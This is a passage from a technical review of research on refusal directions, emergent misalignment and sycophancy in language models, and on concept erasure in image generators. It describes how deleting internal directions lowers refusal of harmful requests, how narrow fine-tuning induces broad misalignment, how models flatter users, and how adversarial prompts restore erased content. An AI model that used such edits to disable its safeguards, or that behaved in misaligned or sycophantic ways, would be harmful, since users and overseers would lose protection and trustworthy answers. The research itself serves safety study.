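Experiments with shorter lists give better evidence. The researchers averaged the directions of the ten highest-ranked features for each kind and added the result to the model's representations. Refusals of harmful and benign requests mostly rose together, as they had with the original directions. Random features had much weaker effects. Features also reconstructed the original directions well, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

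A language model labelled each feature using the prompts that activated it most. Shared features often responded to harmful or prohibited requests, while specific ones responded to things like stock tips or requests to translate audio. Some labels changed with the data, so a feature that occurs in every list does not necessarily mean the same thing in each. For example, one shared feature seemed to represent harmful public messages when labelled using the combined dataset, but requests for unsupported media when labelled using only requests beyond the model's abilities.

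Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied two kinds of refusal by comparing harmful requests with requests for Gemma's hidden instructions, such as its system prompt. For each kind, they fitted a linear classifier to separate the requests from neutral questions. The two classifiers' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25. The direction for harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with a difference-in-means direction like that of Arditi and colleagues, compared with 0.24 for the hidden-instructions direction.

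Khindkar and Povarova then switched off autoencoder features aligned with each direction and found that an edit fitted to one kind of refusal barely changed the other. Switching off the features for harmful requests lowered the refusal rate for such requests from 100% to 55%, but the rate for hidden instructions stayed at 100%. Switching off the features for hidden instructions lowered that rate from 100% to 35%, while the rate for harmful requests fell only to 95%.

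The drop to 35% occurred partly because many formal refusals were reworded as softer deflections. A separate measure of how far the model complied showed no clear change. Any erasure test that relies on recognising certain phrases has this problem, because an edit may remove the phrases but leave the behaviour.

The wording of a refusal can also change while the decision to refuse stays the same. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction to requests for hidden instructions, the model still usually refused, but it began to describe the requests as harmful or illegal. These safety terms rose from 2.6 to 10.4 matches per 100 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 1.1–2.2 for random directions. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. The two kinds of refusal seem to share a tendency to refuse but differ in how they express it. However, the evidence comes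 from one model family, and most experiments used only 10–20 test prompts of each kind.

### Whether the directions reflect topics

The directions for different kinds of refusal might represent the topics of the prompts, since each kind involves different requests. Prompts about hate speech and prompts about missing attachments would have different average representations even if the same internal mechanism made the model refuse both.

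Joad and colleagues offer two replies. First, they sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every kind of refusal covered many of them. Politics and law appeared in all eleven kinds, and technology and health each appeared in ten. The kinds of refusal therefore don't simply match topics, but the proportions of topics can still differ between kinds. A difference in means weights each topic by its share of the prompts, so unequal proportions would leave some information about topics in the direction.

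Second, they used a language model to rewrite prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the same topic. They rebuilt the directions from the rewritten prompts and tested them on 50 harmful requests in Gemma. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26. When they rewrote three other kinds of prompt as safety prompts, refusals on safety grounds rose from 26 to between 30 and 33. Two other kinds of rewriting had no clear effect.

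The large change from 6 to 26 is good evidence that directions can carry information about the reason for refusal as well as the topic. The smaller changes are much less convincing with only 50 responses. None of this shows that the low cosines between kinds come mainly from refusal, because a shared pool of benign prompts cannot cancel the topics and styles of eleven different sets. A better test would compare matched requests, such as requests to transcribe a missing recording and requests to tidy up a transcript the user supplied.

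### Concept cones and the single-direction claim

The experiments above start from labelled kinds of refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used optimisation to search for any direction that controls refusal of harmful requests. The directions they found increased refusal when added and reduced it when deleted, while leaving responses to harmless requests largely unchanged.

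They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. Given perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$, a cone contains every combination

$$\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

except zero. The coefficients cannot be negative because reversing a direction would tend to reverse its effect. In a two-dimensional cone, for example, $b_1$, $b_2$ and everything between them should control refusal.

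Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Higher-dimensional cones were less reliable because more of the directions sampled from them had weak effects. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones did. In the smallest Gemma model, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four.

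Perpendicular directions can still affect one another, because later layers are nonlinear. The researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, yet deleting either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting either one leaves the cosine similarity between the representation and the other direction unchanged at every layer examined.

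They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal. Each direction tended to be weaker than the previous ones, but in the smallest Gemma model their effects added up when the researchers deleted several together. This suggests that the directions influence partly separate mechanisms. However, the researchers optimised all of them towards the same target responses, so the search may have missed others.

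A cone shows that the model has several ways to control one behaviour, but it does not show that refusal is heterogeneous, since all the cone's directions may affect the same requests. Refusal appears to be both heterogeneous and controllable in several ways.

The 2024 claim therefore holds in a limited form. One well-chosen direction can strongly influence refusals of harmful requests, but other directions can too, and it may not affect refusals for other reasons. The evidence for a shared core comes mostly from experiments that add a direction, which can work even if the direction only partly overlaps with the core. Deletion experiments are more relevant to erasure, and they show that deleting a direction affects some types of refusal more than others, even when the pooled result looks good.

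### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with medicine. The comparison here is between separately trained copies of one model, so a direction shared by the copies would mean that different training sets changed the model in a similar way.

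Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found similar misalignment directions in models trained on different datasets. They derived each direction by comparing a model's average representations of misaligned and aligned answers, and the directions mostly had cosine similarities with each other above 0.8. Deleting one model's direction from other models also reduced their misalignment.

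Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that the similarity extends to parts of the network. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) by how much they contributed to the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies.

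Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model reduced misalignment substantially:

| Training data | Before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Outputs that Haseeb and Tahir transplanted from one copy to another reproduced, on average, 59–119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The tests used only nine prompts, but the results are consistent with a shared core.

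All three datasets consist of advice, however. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models trained on insecure code. In the language model Olmo, the average cosine was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. The format of the examples accounted for part of this difference. In Qwen, rewriting the medical examples as code produced a direction whose cosine with the original medical direction was only 0.46.

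Deleting the wrong direction even increased misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Deleting its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but deleting the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. One possible reason is that projection sets a component to zero whether it was positive or negative. If a negative component had been restraining misalignment, deleting it would increase misalignment.

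The shared direction may therefore be specific to misalignment learned from advice and ordinary conversation. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a similar limit in a related setting, where misalignment directions also differed between domains. An engineer who tested transfer only between medical, financial and sports advice would have no reason to suspect this limit, because these sub-types differ in subject but not in format.

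### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, which means excessively agreeing with or flattering the user, separates more clearly into different kinds. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) studies two of them: agreeing with a claim that the model knows to be false, and praising the user. It also includes genuine agreement, where the user's claim is correct. This is a neighbouring concept that an edit against sycophancy should preserve.

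In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. These layers apparently represented agreement in the same way whether or not the claim was true. The cosine fell to about 0.07 in the middle layers and rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions in all layers, with cosines below 0.2.

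The behaviours also responded separately when Vennemeyer and colleagues added or subtracted each one's direction. In the same Qwen model, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the larger of its effects on the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Projecting out the directions for one behaviour generally reduced a linear detector for that behaviour to chance and left the others detectable. In the early layers, however, removing the directions for either kind of agreement also made the other harder to detect.

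Yet earlier researchers had steered sycophancy with one direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this with the EleutherAI result described earlier, that a difference in means overlaps with every linear score that predicts the label better than a constant guess. A direction for "sycophancy" can therefore shift both praise and false agreement, even if the model represents them separately. As with refusal, shifting several sub-types together does not show that deleting the direction would remove them all.

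The result may also depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, divided sycophantic agreement into two further kinds. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim, then gives in when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral, then adopts the user's opinion. The table shows how similar the two kinds were in two models, including how well probes trained on one kind detected the other.

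| Measurement | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC, trained and tested on factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC, trained on opinion, tested on factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, trained and tested on opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, trained on factual, tested on opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, trained on both, tested on factual | 0.98 | 0.92 |
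| AUROC, trained on both, tested on opinion | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The two kinds had nearly the same direction in Gemma but not in Llama. A probe trained on both kinds did well in both models, so the difference was visible only in the cosines and the transfer between kinds. Some of the difference may come from the data, because each model generated its own responses. Baez and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed some features when matching the datasets.

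In Llama, steering reduced sycophancy more when each kind had its own direction and strength. With one combined direction, the lowest rates Baez and colleagues could reach while keeping the responses usable were 11% for factual sycophancy and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With separate directions and strengths, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. They did not run this comparison in Gemma, where the two directions were so similar that adding a second would have helped less.

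## Broad concepts in image generators

Several methods for image generators also use separate signals for the different kinds of a broad concept, such as violence.

They build on the steering described earlier, which adjusts the network's noise prediction. Let $z$ be the noisy picture, $\epsilon(z,c)$ the prediction given the user's prompt $c$, $\epsilon(z)$ the prediction without a prompt, and $n$ a negative prompt that describes the unwanted content. The adjusted prediction is

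$$\epsilon(z)+\alpha\,[\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z)]-\beta\,[\epsilon(z,n)-\epsilon(z)].$$

The first bracket is the contribution of the user's prompt, and $\alpha$ is often 7.5. The second bracket is the contribution of the negative prompt, which reflects what the network associates with $n$. If $n$ is "violence" and the network mostly associates that word with blood, the subtraction mostly removes blood.

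### A prototype for each mode

Cai and colleagues distinguish narrow concepts, such as Pikachu, from broad ones, such as "sexual" or "violent". They argue that a broad concept has several modes, each in its own compact region of the embedding space, and that no single signal can remove them all. Their method represents each mode by a vector called a prototype, which they find in four steps:

1. They write 400 prompts that contain the concept. For each, they write a counterpart that leaves the concept out and keeps everything else, for example by changing a nude figure to one in casual clothing.
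2. The generator draws four pictures from each prompt, with the same random seeds for both prompts in a pair. CLIP, which maps pictures and texts into a shared space, turns each picture into a vector. Subtracting every "without" vector from every "with" vector gives 16 differences per pair, or 6,400 in all.
3. The k-means algorithm sorts the differences into 16 clusters. The average of each cluster is an image prototype.
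4. The generator takes text as input, so they optimise a short sequence of artificial word vectors for each image prototype, until CLIP's vector for the sequence points in nearly the same direction.

At run time, the method compares the user's prompt with each text prototype and uses the closest one as the negative prompt. If no prototype is similar enough, the method leaves the guidance unchanged.

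With only one cluster, the image prototype would be the average of all the differences, which is the difference in means between pictures with and without the concept. Clustering replaces that average with sixteen, each closer to the differences in its own group. But the method still subtracts only one prototype per prompt. If a prompt describes a riot with gunfire and bloodshed, the closest prototype may be the one for riots, and the method then doesn't target the guns or the blood.

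### Results on seven categories of harm

The main test used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) collected from a website where people share generated pictures. The paper assigned each prompt to at least one of seven categories of inappropriate content. Only about 1.5% of the prompts are toxic as text, so a method that reacts only to explicit words would miss most of them.

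Cai and colleagues pooled the prototypes for all seven categories and applied them to the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. Q16, an automatic detector, then flagged pictures as inappropriate. The table shows how much each method reduced the share of flagged pictures relative to the unedited model.

| Category | Flagged, unedited | ESD | RECE | SAFREE | TRCE | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
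| Hate | 21.2% | −83% | −80% | −77% | −63% | −82% |
| Harassment | 19.7% | −68% | −69% | −50% | −69% | −69% |
| Illegal activity | 19.4% | −14% | −69% | −44% | −82% | −72% |
| Self-harm | 35.5% | −69% | −76% | −80% | −86% | −89% |
| Sexual | 54.5% | −70% | −84% | −90% | −97% | −97% |
| Shocking | 42.1% | −62% | −77% | −67% | −81% | −76% |
| Violence | 40.1% | −84% | −65% | −76% | −85% | −86% |
| Overall | 35.6% | −66% | −76% | −75% | −84% | −85% |

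ESD fine-tunes the network so that its predictions for an unwanted prompt match those for an unrelated one. It had the most uneven results, cutting flagged violence from 40.1% to 6.3% but illegal activity only from 19.4% to 16.7%. Its overall reduction of 66% obscures how little illegal activity changed.

Prototypes had the best overall result, and their smallest reduction in any category was 69%. But RECE, which applies the UCE formula repeatedly without prototypes, was more consistent, with reductions between 65% and 84%. RECE's weakest category was violence, where ESD did best. A method can therefore cover the categories fairly evenly without separate modes, and the category handled worst varies by method.

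TRCE's overall flagged rate was 5.7%, against 5.2% for the prototypes. If each method drew one picture per prompt, that gap is about the size of its standard error. To cover the concept broadly, TRCE's creators, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), asked a language model for synonyms of the unwanted concept and for safe opposites, then placed both in a variety of prompts. A formula like UCE's maps each unwanted prompt to its safe counterpart at the marker that ends the prompt, because the vector there summarises the whole text, including meanings that no single word expresses. A second stage fine-tunes the early denoising steps, when the outline of the picture forms. TRCE has no explicit sub-types, so its results suggest that varied examples can achieve much of what separate prototypes do.

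TRCE also did better than the prototypes on two of three sets of adversarial prompts, which attackers had optimised to bring back erased content, and matched them on the third. On one set, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against TRCE and 14.5% against the prototypes. But TRCE took about half an hour to prepare, compared with a few seconds for the prototypes.

### How many prototypes are needed

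The methods differ in many ways besides the number of prototypes, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of having several. Cai and colleagues therefore varied the number from 1 to 128, doubling it each time, for the categories "sexual" and "shocking". They measured how often a detector flagged the pictures and how well the pictures matched their prompts.

As the number of prototypes rose from 1 to 16, the detector flagged fewer pictures, but the pictures also matched their prompts less well. Beyond 16, the match largely recovered while the flag rate stayed fairly low. The paper uses 16 as the best compromise, although it also reports that larger sets kept most of the suppression with less damage.

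This is the most direct evidence that one signal is too few for these two concepts, but part of the effect may have another explanation. The method intervenes only when at least one prototype is similar enough to the prompt, and a larger set is more likely to contain such a prototype. Larger sets may therefore suppress the concepts more because the method intervenes more often. Repeating the test with the threshold adjusted so that the method intervened equally often for every set would separate the two effects.

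For narrow concepts, the researchers used one prototype per artistic style and two per cartoon character. They did not report a similar test of whether more prototypes would help.

### What the evidence says about violence

The seven I2P categories are separate harms, one of which is violence. The figures show how evenly a method covers hate, self-harm and the rest, but Cai and colleagues did not score bloodshed, gunfights and riots separately. Their evidence that other methods miss gunfights and riots is mainly example pictures.

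They also looked up the words closest to each prototype. Of the twelve violence prototypes they list, two are close to "protester" and "riots", and one to "bloody", "slaughter" and "gore". Others are close to "stadiums" and "cheerleader", or to "bartender" and "waitress". None of the twelve has a word for guns among its closest matches. The similarities are low, at most 0.18, so the words are only a rough guide to what a prototype represents.

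K-means divides any data into as many clusters as the user requests, so the clusters do not prove that violence has distinct modes. Some clusters also reflect the training data more than the concept. Five of the sixteen prototypes for illegal activity concern graffiti, which the researchers attribute to captions that associate graffiti with vandalism. Comparing the cosines between the prototypes with those from repeated samples of one kind of violence would give better evidence of heterogeneity.

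The comparison figures also need some caution. Cai and colleagues copied the results for ESD, RECE and SLD (the steering method from *Safe Latent Diffusion*) from the TRCE paper. The SLD row, which the table above omits, looks wrong. Its overall rate of 35.6% is identical to the unedited model's, yet six of its seven categories are at or below 22.9%. Only hate is higher, at 41.1%, so a weighted average would reach 35.6% only if hate prompts made up about 70% of it. A copying error seems more likely. That is a reason to check ESD's unusually poor result on illegal activity independently, though it does not show that the ESD row is wrong.

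Detectors also make mistakes. Q16 gives only a yes-or-no answer, so a picture that no longer shows anything recognisable can count as a success. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, scored the same pictures with Q16 and with a vision-language model, which can also label a picture as off-topic. For illegal activity, RECE reduced the share of pictures that Q16 flagged from 70% to 37%. But the vision-language model labelled 85% of RECE's pictures as off-topic, so these pictures accounted for most of the apparent success.

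### Families of examples within a concept

Kil and colleagues divide each unsafe concept into families by hand, with help from a language model, rather than by clustering. Their four families for violence are blood and gore, weapon threats, physical combat, and dramatic distress. Each family contains a few example pictures and pairs of harmful and safe phrases, such as "blood splatter" with "clean scene" and "knife attack" with "handshake".

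The method makes three decisions as the picture forms:

- **When to intervene.** It compares the prompt's contribution to the noise prediction with that of the concept as a whole. Once their cosine passes a threshold, guidance stays on for the remaining steps.
- **Where to intervene.** The cross-attention layers show how strongly each part of the picture responds to each family's phrases and example pictures. Each location goes to the family with the strongest response.
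- **How to change the picture.** At each location, the method subtracts the contribution of that family's harmful phrases and adds the contribution of its safe ones.

Unlike the prototype method, it can therefore act on blood in one part of a picture and a weapon in another. Its standard form is about five times slower than the unedited model because it makes extra predictions.

The researchers tested it on 60 I2P prompts from each category, chosen because Q16 rated them especially harmful. The vision-language model labelled each picture as safe, partly harmful, fully harmful or off-topic, and the researchers counted the first two labels as successes when calculating the safety rate. When they erased one category at a time, the safety rate averaged 73.6% across the seven categories, compared with 35.0% for the unedited model and 64.8% for TRCE. CASteer, which uses precomputed steering vectors,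 did slightly better on violence (90.0% against 88.3%) but reached only 23.3% on shocking content, where the method with families reached 93.3%.

Kil and colleagues isolated the effect of the families by averaging all of a concept's examples into one set of vectors and leaving everything else unchanged. The table compares the two versions, and all values are percentages of pictures.

| Category | Safe or partly harmful: pooled → families | Fully harmful: pooled → families | Off-topic: pooled → families |
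|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 98.3 → 98.3 | 1.7 → 1.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Violence | 85.0 → 88.3 | 1.7 → 5.0 | 13.3 → 6.7 |
| Self-harm | 46.7 → 58.3 | 31.7 → 28.3 | 21.7 → 13.3 |
| Shocking | 91.7 → 93.3 | 8.3 → 3.3 | 0.0 → 3.3 |
| Illegal activity | 36.7 → 46.7 | 11.7 → 15.0 | 51.7 → 38.3 |
| Harassment | 56.7 → 63.3 | 16.7 → 15.0 | 26.7 → 21.7 |
| Hate | 58.3 → 66.7 | 16.7 → 16.7 | 25.0 → 16.7 |
| Average | 67.6 → 73.6 | 12.6 → 12.1 | 19.8 → 14.3 |

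Families raised the average safety rate by 6.0 points, but 5.5 of those points came from fewer off-topic pictures. The share of fully harmful pictures hardly changed. For violence, it rose from one in 60 to three in 60, which could easily be chance.

If pooling simply left some kinds of violence untouched, we would expect a different result. A likely reason is that this method subtracts a large multiple of the pooled direction. As with refusal, a direction that only partly overlaps with each sub-type can still strongly affect all of them if the multiple is large enough. But the edit is less precise, because the average of "clean scene", "handshake" and "friendly chat" does not describe any particular scene, and steering every part of the picture towards it can lose the subject. In this experiment, the main benefit of separate families was to reduce this unintended damage to the picture.

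The size of the benefit is uncertain. The 6.0-point gain amounts to about 25 of 420 pictures, and both versions used settings that the researchers had tuned for the version with families. But the result does not seem to depend on carefully chosen phrases. When the researchers replaced each family's harmful phrases with just the family's name, the average safety rate was 71.0%, still above the pooled version's 67.6%.

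The vision-language model also labels too many pictures as fully harmful. In a comparison with human labels on 328 pictures, it gave that label to 32 of the 34 that people considered fully harmful, but also to 53 others. The figures for fully harmful pictures are therefore probably too high for both versions.

The same study gives some support to the gap between violence and illegal activity in ESD's results. When Kil and colleagues rescored their pictures with Q16, nine of the ten methods reduced flagged violence by a larger proportion than flagged illegal activity. They did not include ESD in this test, but illegal activity seems harder to suppress in general, at least as measured by Q16.

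### Erasing a class and asking for its members

Harm categories have vague boundaries and no agreed list of sub-types. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* avoids this problem by using everyday objects. Its benchmark contains 79 objects in 11 classes, such as cars and bicycles in the class "vehicle". Each object has 64 prompts, ranging from its name alone to descriptions with up to three attributes, such as "small red metallic car". The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and generated four images per prompt.

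They ran two tests of coverage. In the first, they erased an object and then prompted the model for it with different attributes. In the second, they erased a whole class and then prompted the model for its members, with and without attributes. They also checked whether the models could still generate other objects. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested content. The second column is the average over the 11 classes.

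| Method | Erased object, with attributes | Members of an erased class | Objects to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 84.2% | 66.9% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 83.5% | 57.6% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 81.3% | 55.5% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 83.3% | 53.3% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 84.3% | 53.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 83.4% | 54.9% |

Erasing an object removed most of its variants, though far from all. The further a description was from the plain name, the more often the object reappeared. In one example, the generator no longer drew "a bird" after erasure by any of the methods, but it still drew "a red bird". Results were similar across the three vision-language models used to check the pictures, and in two other versions of Stable Diffusion.

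The averages combine objects with very different rates. After RECE, the model still produced a recognisable fork 13% of the time and a recognisable teddy bear 73% of the time. Part of this gap existed before the edit, when the rates were 37% for forks and 97% for teddy bears. But RECE also reduced the rate for forks by about two thirds and the rate for teddy bears by only a quarter.

Erasing a class had much less effect on its members. After the experimenters erased "vehicle", CLIP still recognised vehicles in 92–95% of the pictures, compared with 96% before. The rate stayed above 80% for every method in seven of the eleven classes. The figure is eight in the paper's text, but in its table electronics fall slightly below 80% for three methods. The largest drops were for kitchen items, from 95% to 59–66%, and for indoor objects, from 86% to 57–62%.

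The two tests may differ so much because an edit like UCE's has little effect on prompts whose vectors overlap little with that of the erased concept. "Red car" overlaps heavily with "car" because it contains the word, but "car" may overlap little with "vehicle" even though every car is a vehicle. The other methods work differently, but most of them also start from the name of the erased concept.

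How much the members of a class have in common does not predict whether the class resists erasure. Vehicles share many visual features with each other, as do animals, yet erasing these class names had almost no effect. The "indoor" class had one of the largest drops, although its members, which include books, scissors, teddy bears and toothbrushes, share little except the label. Class names are therefore a poor guide to what an edit will affect. One response is to build the relations between concepts into the method, as *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) does by assigning broader supertypes to the concepts it erases.

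The edits also affected objects outside the target class. Erasing "cup" reduced the share of recognisable wine glasses from 91% to 41–47%. In general, the closer an object was to the erased one in CLIP's text space, the more the edit affected it. The same edit can thus miss parts of a category and affect objects outside it, because it follows similarity between prompts rather than the category's boundaries.

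Erasing an object can also cause its attributes to spread to other objects. After "bench" was erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird sometimes produced a wooden bird. Across such prompts, the second object had the erased object's attribute in 35% of pictures before erasure and 52–61% after.

### Erasing variants one at a time

If erasing "couch" leaves some couches behind, one remedy is to also erase variants such as "red couch" and "large couch". *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* compared erasing all the variants in one combined edit with erasing them one at a time. Sequential edits worked better for every method compared. In the paper's examples, the models still drew couches and teddy bears after a combined edit covering all 63 variants. After sequential edits, no model drew a teddy bear, but two still drew objects resembling couches.

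For methods like UCE, one possible reason is the penalty on changing the weights. In a combined edit, the penalty depends on how far the weights move from their original values. In a sequence of edits, it depends only on how far they move from the values left by the previous edit, so the total change can grow much larger.

Suppose the plain name and its 63 variants all have nearly the same vector of length one, there are no concepts to preserve, and the term's weight is $\lambda=10$. A combined edit moves the output $64/(64+10)$, or 86%, of the way to its replacement. When the edits are made in sequence, each closes $1/11$ of the remaining gap, so after 64 edits $(10/11)^{64}$, or about 0.2%, of the original gap remains. A combined edit with a smaller $\lambda$ would also move the output further, so a fair comparison would need both approaches to damage other concepts equally.

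## Edits that use several directions or a nonlinear map

An engineer can erase "couch" by listing its variants and erasing each one. The same approach works for edits to representations, where the engineer removes the shift associated with each sub-type on the list.

### Fitting the edit to sub-type labels

LEACE accepts a label with any number of classes, so the simplest remedy is to replace "violent" and "non-violent" with four classes: bloodshed, gunfights, riots and none. With $K$ sub-types plus absence there are $K+1$ classes, so LEACE deletes up to $K$ directions. All the class means then coincide and every residue is zero. A linear classifier with these four labels can no longer recover "violence" through its sub-types, although one with finer labels still might. The edit deletes only three of perhaps 768 dimensions.

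Similar sub-types may not each need their own direction. Suppose the $K$ shifts all have length one, so their squared lengths add up to $K$, and every pair has the same cosine $c$. Deleting the average direction removes $1+(K-1)c$ of this total, and each further perpendicular direction removes only $1-c$. With ten sub-types and a cosine of 0.9, the first direction removes 9.1 of the 10 units and the other nine remove 0.1 each. At a cosine of 0.3, the first removes 3.7 and the others 0.7 each, so deleting only one direction would leave most of the total in place.

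The larger drawback is the amount of data needed, because the engineer has to estimate every shift separately. Suppose a shift has length 3 and examples vary with a standard deviation of one in each of 768 dimensions. An average over $n$ examples then misses the true mean by about $\sqrt{768/n}$. With 100 gunfight pictures the error is 2.8, almost as long as the shift itself, and projecting out the estimated direction leaves about 68% of the true shift. With 10,000 pictures it leaves about 9%. Real representations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the error is smaller, but He and colleagues ran into the same problem when TC-LEACE estimated a direction from about 100 X-rays.

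### Averaging the vectors or removing each one

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to combine existing steering vectors for a concept's sub-types in image generators. The method edits the outputs of the cross-attention layers. To find a concept's vector, it generates pictures from pairs of prompts, such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man", and takes the difference between the layer's mean outputs for the two sets of prompts. The paper uses 50 pairs for a character like Snoopy and 210 for an abstract concept like nudity. During generation, the method subtracts double each output's component along the vector, which reverses the component instead of deleting it. An optional clipping step leaves negative components unchanged.

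The first way to combine the vectors is to average them. Suppose seven sub-types have perpendicular shifts of length one, and the engineer scales their average to length one. Each shift then has an inner product of $1/\sqrt7$ with the scaled average. Subtracting twice a shift's component along this average leaves $1-\tfrac27$, or 71%, of the shift in its original direction and adds a component of −0.29 along each of the other six shifts. Gaintseva and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may work poorly for concepts with little in common.

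Their second method makes the vectors perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure and then removes each one. Without the first step, removing one vector can bring back a component along another that was already removed. Let $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $x=(1,1)$. Projecting $a$ out of $x$ gives $(0,1)$, but then projecting out $b$ gives $(-0.48,\,0.36)$, which again has a component along $a$. Gram–Schmidt replaces $b$ with its part perpendicular to $a$, which is $(0,1)$ after scaling, and the two projections then give $(0,0)$. The order of the vectors makes no difference without clipping, because the edit depends only on the subspace they span. Order can matter when clipping is used, because a different order produces different perpendicular vectors.

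Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for the seven I2P categories of harm. With clipping, the share of pictures flagged as inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 25.6%, compared with 27.0% for the best competing method. The reduction was smallest for harassment (32%) and hate (34%) and largest for sexual content (66%). They tested perpendicular vectors on two unrelated concepts, nudity and Snoopy. A detector found 646 nude body parts in the unedited model's pictures, 7 after they erased nudity alone and 15 after they erased both concepts. Snoopy's similarity score fell from 78.5 to 48.5 when they erased Snoopy alone and to 50.4 when they erased both. Erasing a second concept therefore hardly weakened the erasure of the first. Because they tested averaged and perpendicular vectors on different concepts, these results don't show how much perpendicular vectors would have improved the result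 for harassment or hate.

### Erasing a subspace at once

Formulas like UCE's match each unwanted prompt to its own replacement, and these requirements start to conflict when there are many prompts. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by using UCE to erase celebrities. A detector still recognised the erased person in 2.5% of pictures after UCE erased ten celebrities, and in 58.7% after it erased a hundred.

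Sun and colleagues treat the targets as a group. They find the subspace spanned by the cross-attention outputs for all the unwanted prompts, then do the same for the replacements. They then look for a rotation $P$ that turns the first subspace towards the second while keeping the outputs for preserved prompts nearly unchanged. A standard matrix factorisation gives the solution in one step, and the weight matrix $M$ becomes $PM$. They chose a rotation because it preserves the lengths of the matrix's columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment, halving the weights hardly affected pictures of cats, rotating all the columns together changed what the pictures showed, and rotating each column independently ruined the pictures.

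To isolate the benefit of the subspace, Sun and colleagues compared it with a rotation that matches each target to its own replacement. With a hundred celebrities to erase, the detector still recognised 7.6% of them after one-by-one matching and 3.4% after subspace matching. The share of other celebrities that remained recognisable rose from 91.4% to 94.4%. The edit took 4.3 seconds. One weakness is that a picture may show something between several replacements instead of the intended one.

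A rotation is reversible, so this edit removes no information from the layer's output. Distances between outputs stay the same, and a newly trained probe would identify each celebrity as well as before. The edit works because the rest of the network does not change and still responds to the old directions. It can make an image generator safer, but it would not protect embeddings that a hospital wants to share.

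Even a narrow concept can need several directions. Nguyen, Tran and Pham studied this in *SuMa* using textual inversion, which adjusts an artificial word vector until the generator draws a chosen concept. They first erased one such vector with a fine-tuning method that redirects a prompt like "grumpy cat" to "cat". This also disabled other vectors for the same concept, whose cosine similarities with the erased one were between 0.6 and 1. But when they repeated the search on the edited model, they found new vectors that brought the concept back. These new vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the earlier ones.

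They then alternated between searching and erasing, and collected the vectors they found. Once they had three, any later vector had an average cosine above 0.6 with the subspace these spanned. After they erased two of the vectors together, a new search still recovered the concept in 85.3% of pictures, compared with 3.2% after they erased three. The targets, such as Grumpy Cat and the robot R2D2, have no obvious sub-types. The three vectors are probably different ways to prompt for the same thing, much like the directions in a refusal cone, so needing to erase several directions is not in itself evidence that a concept has sub-types.

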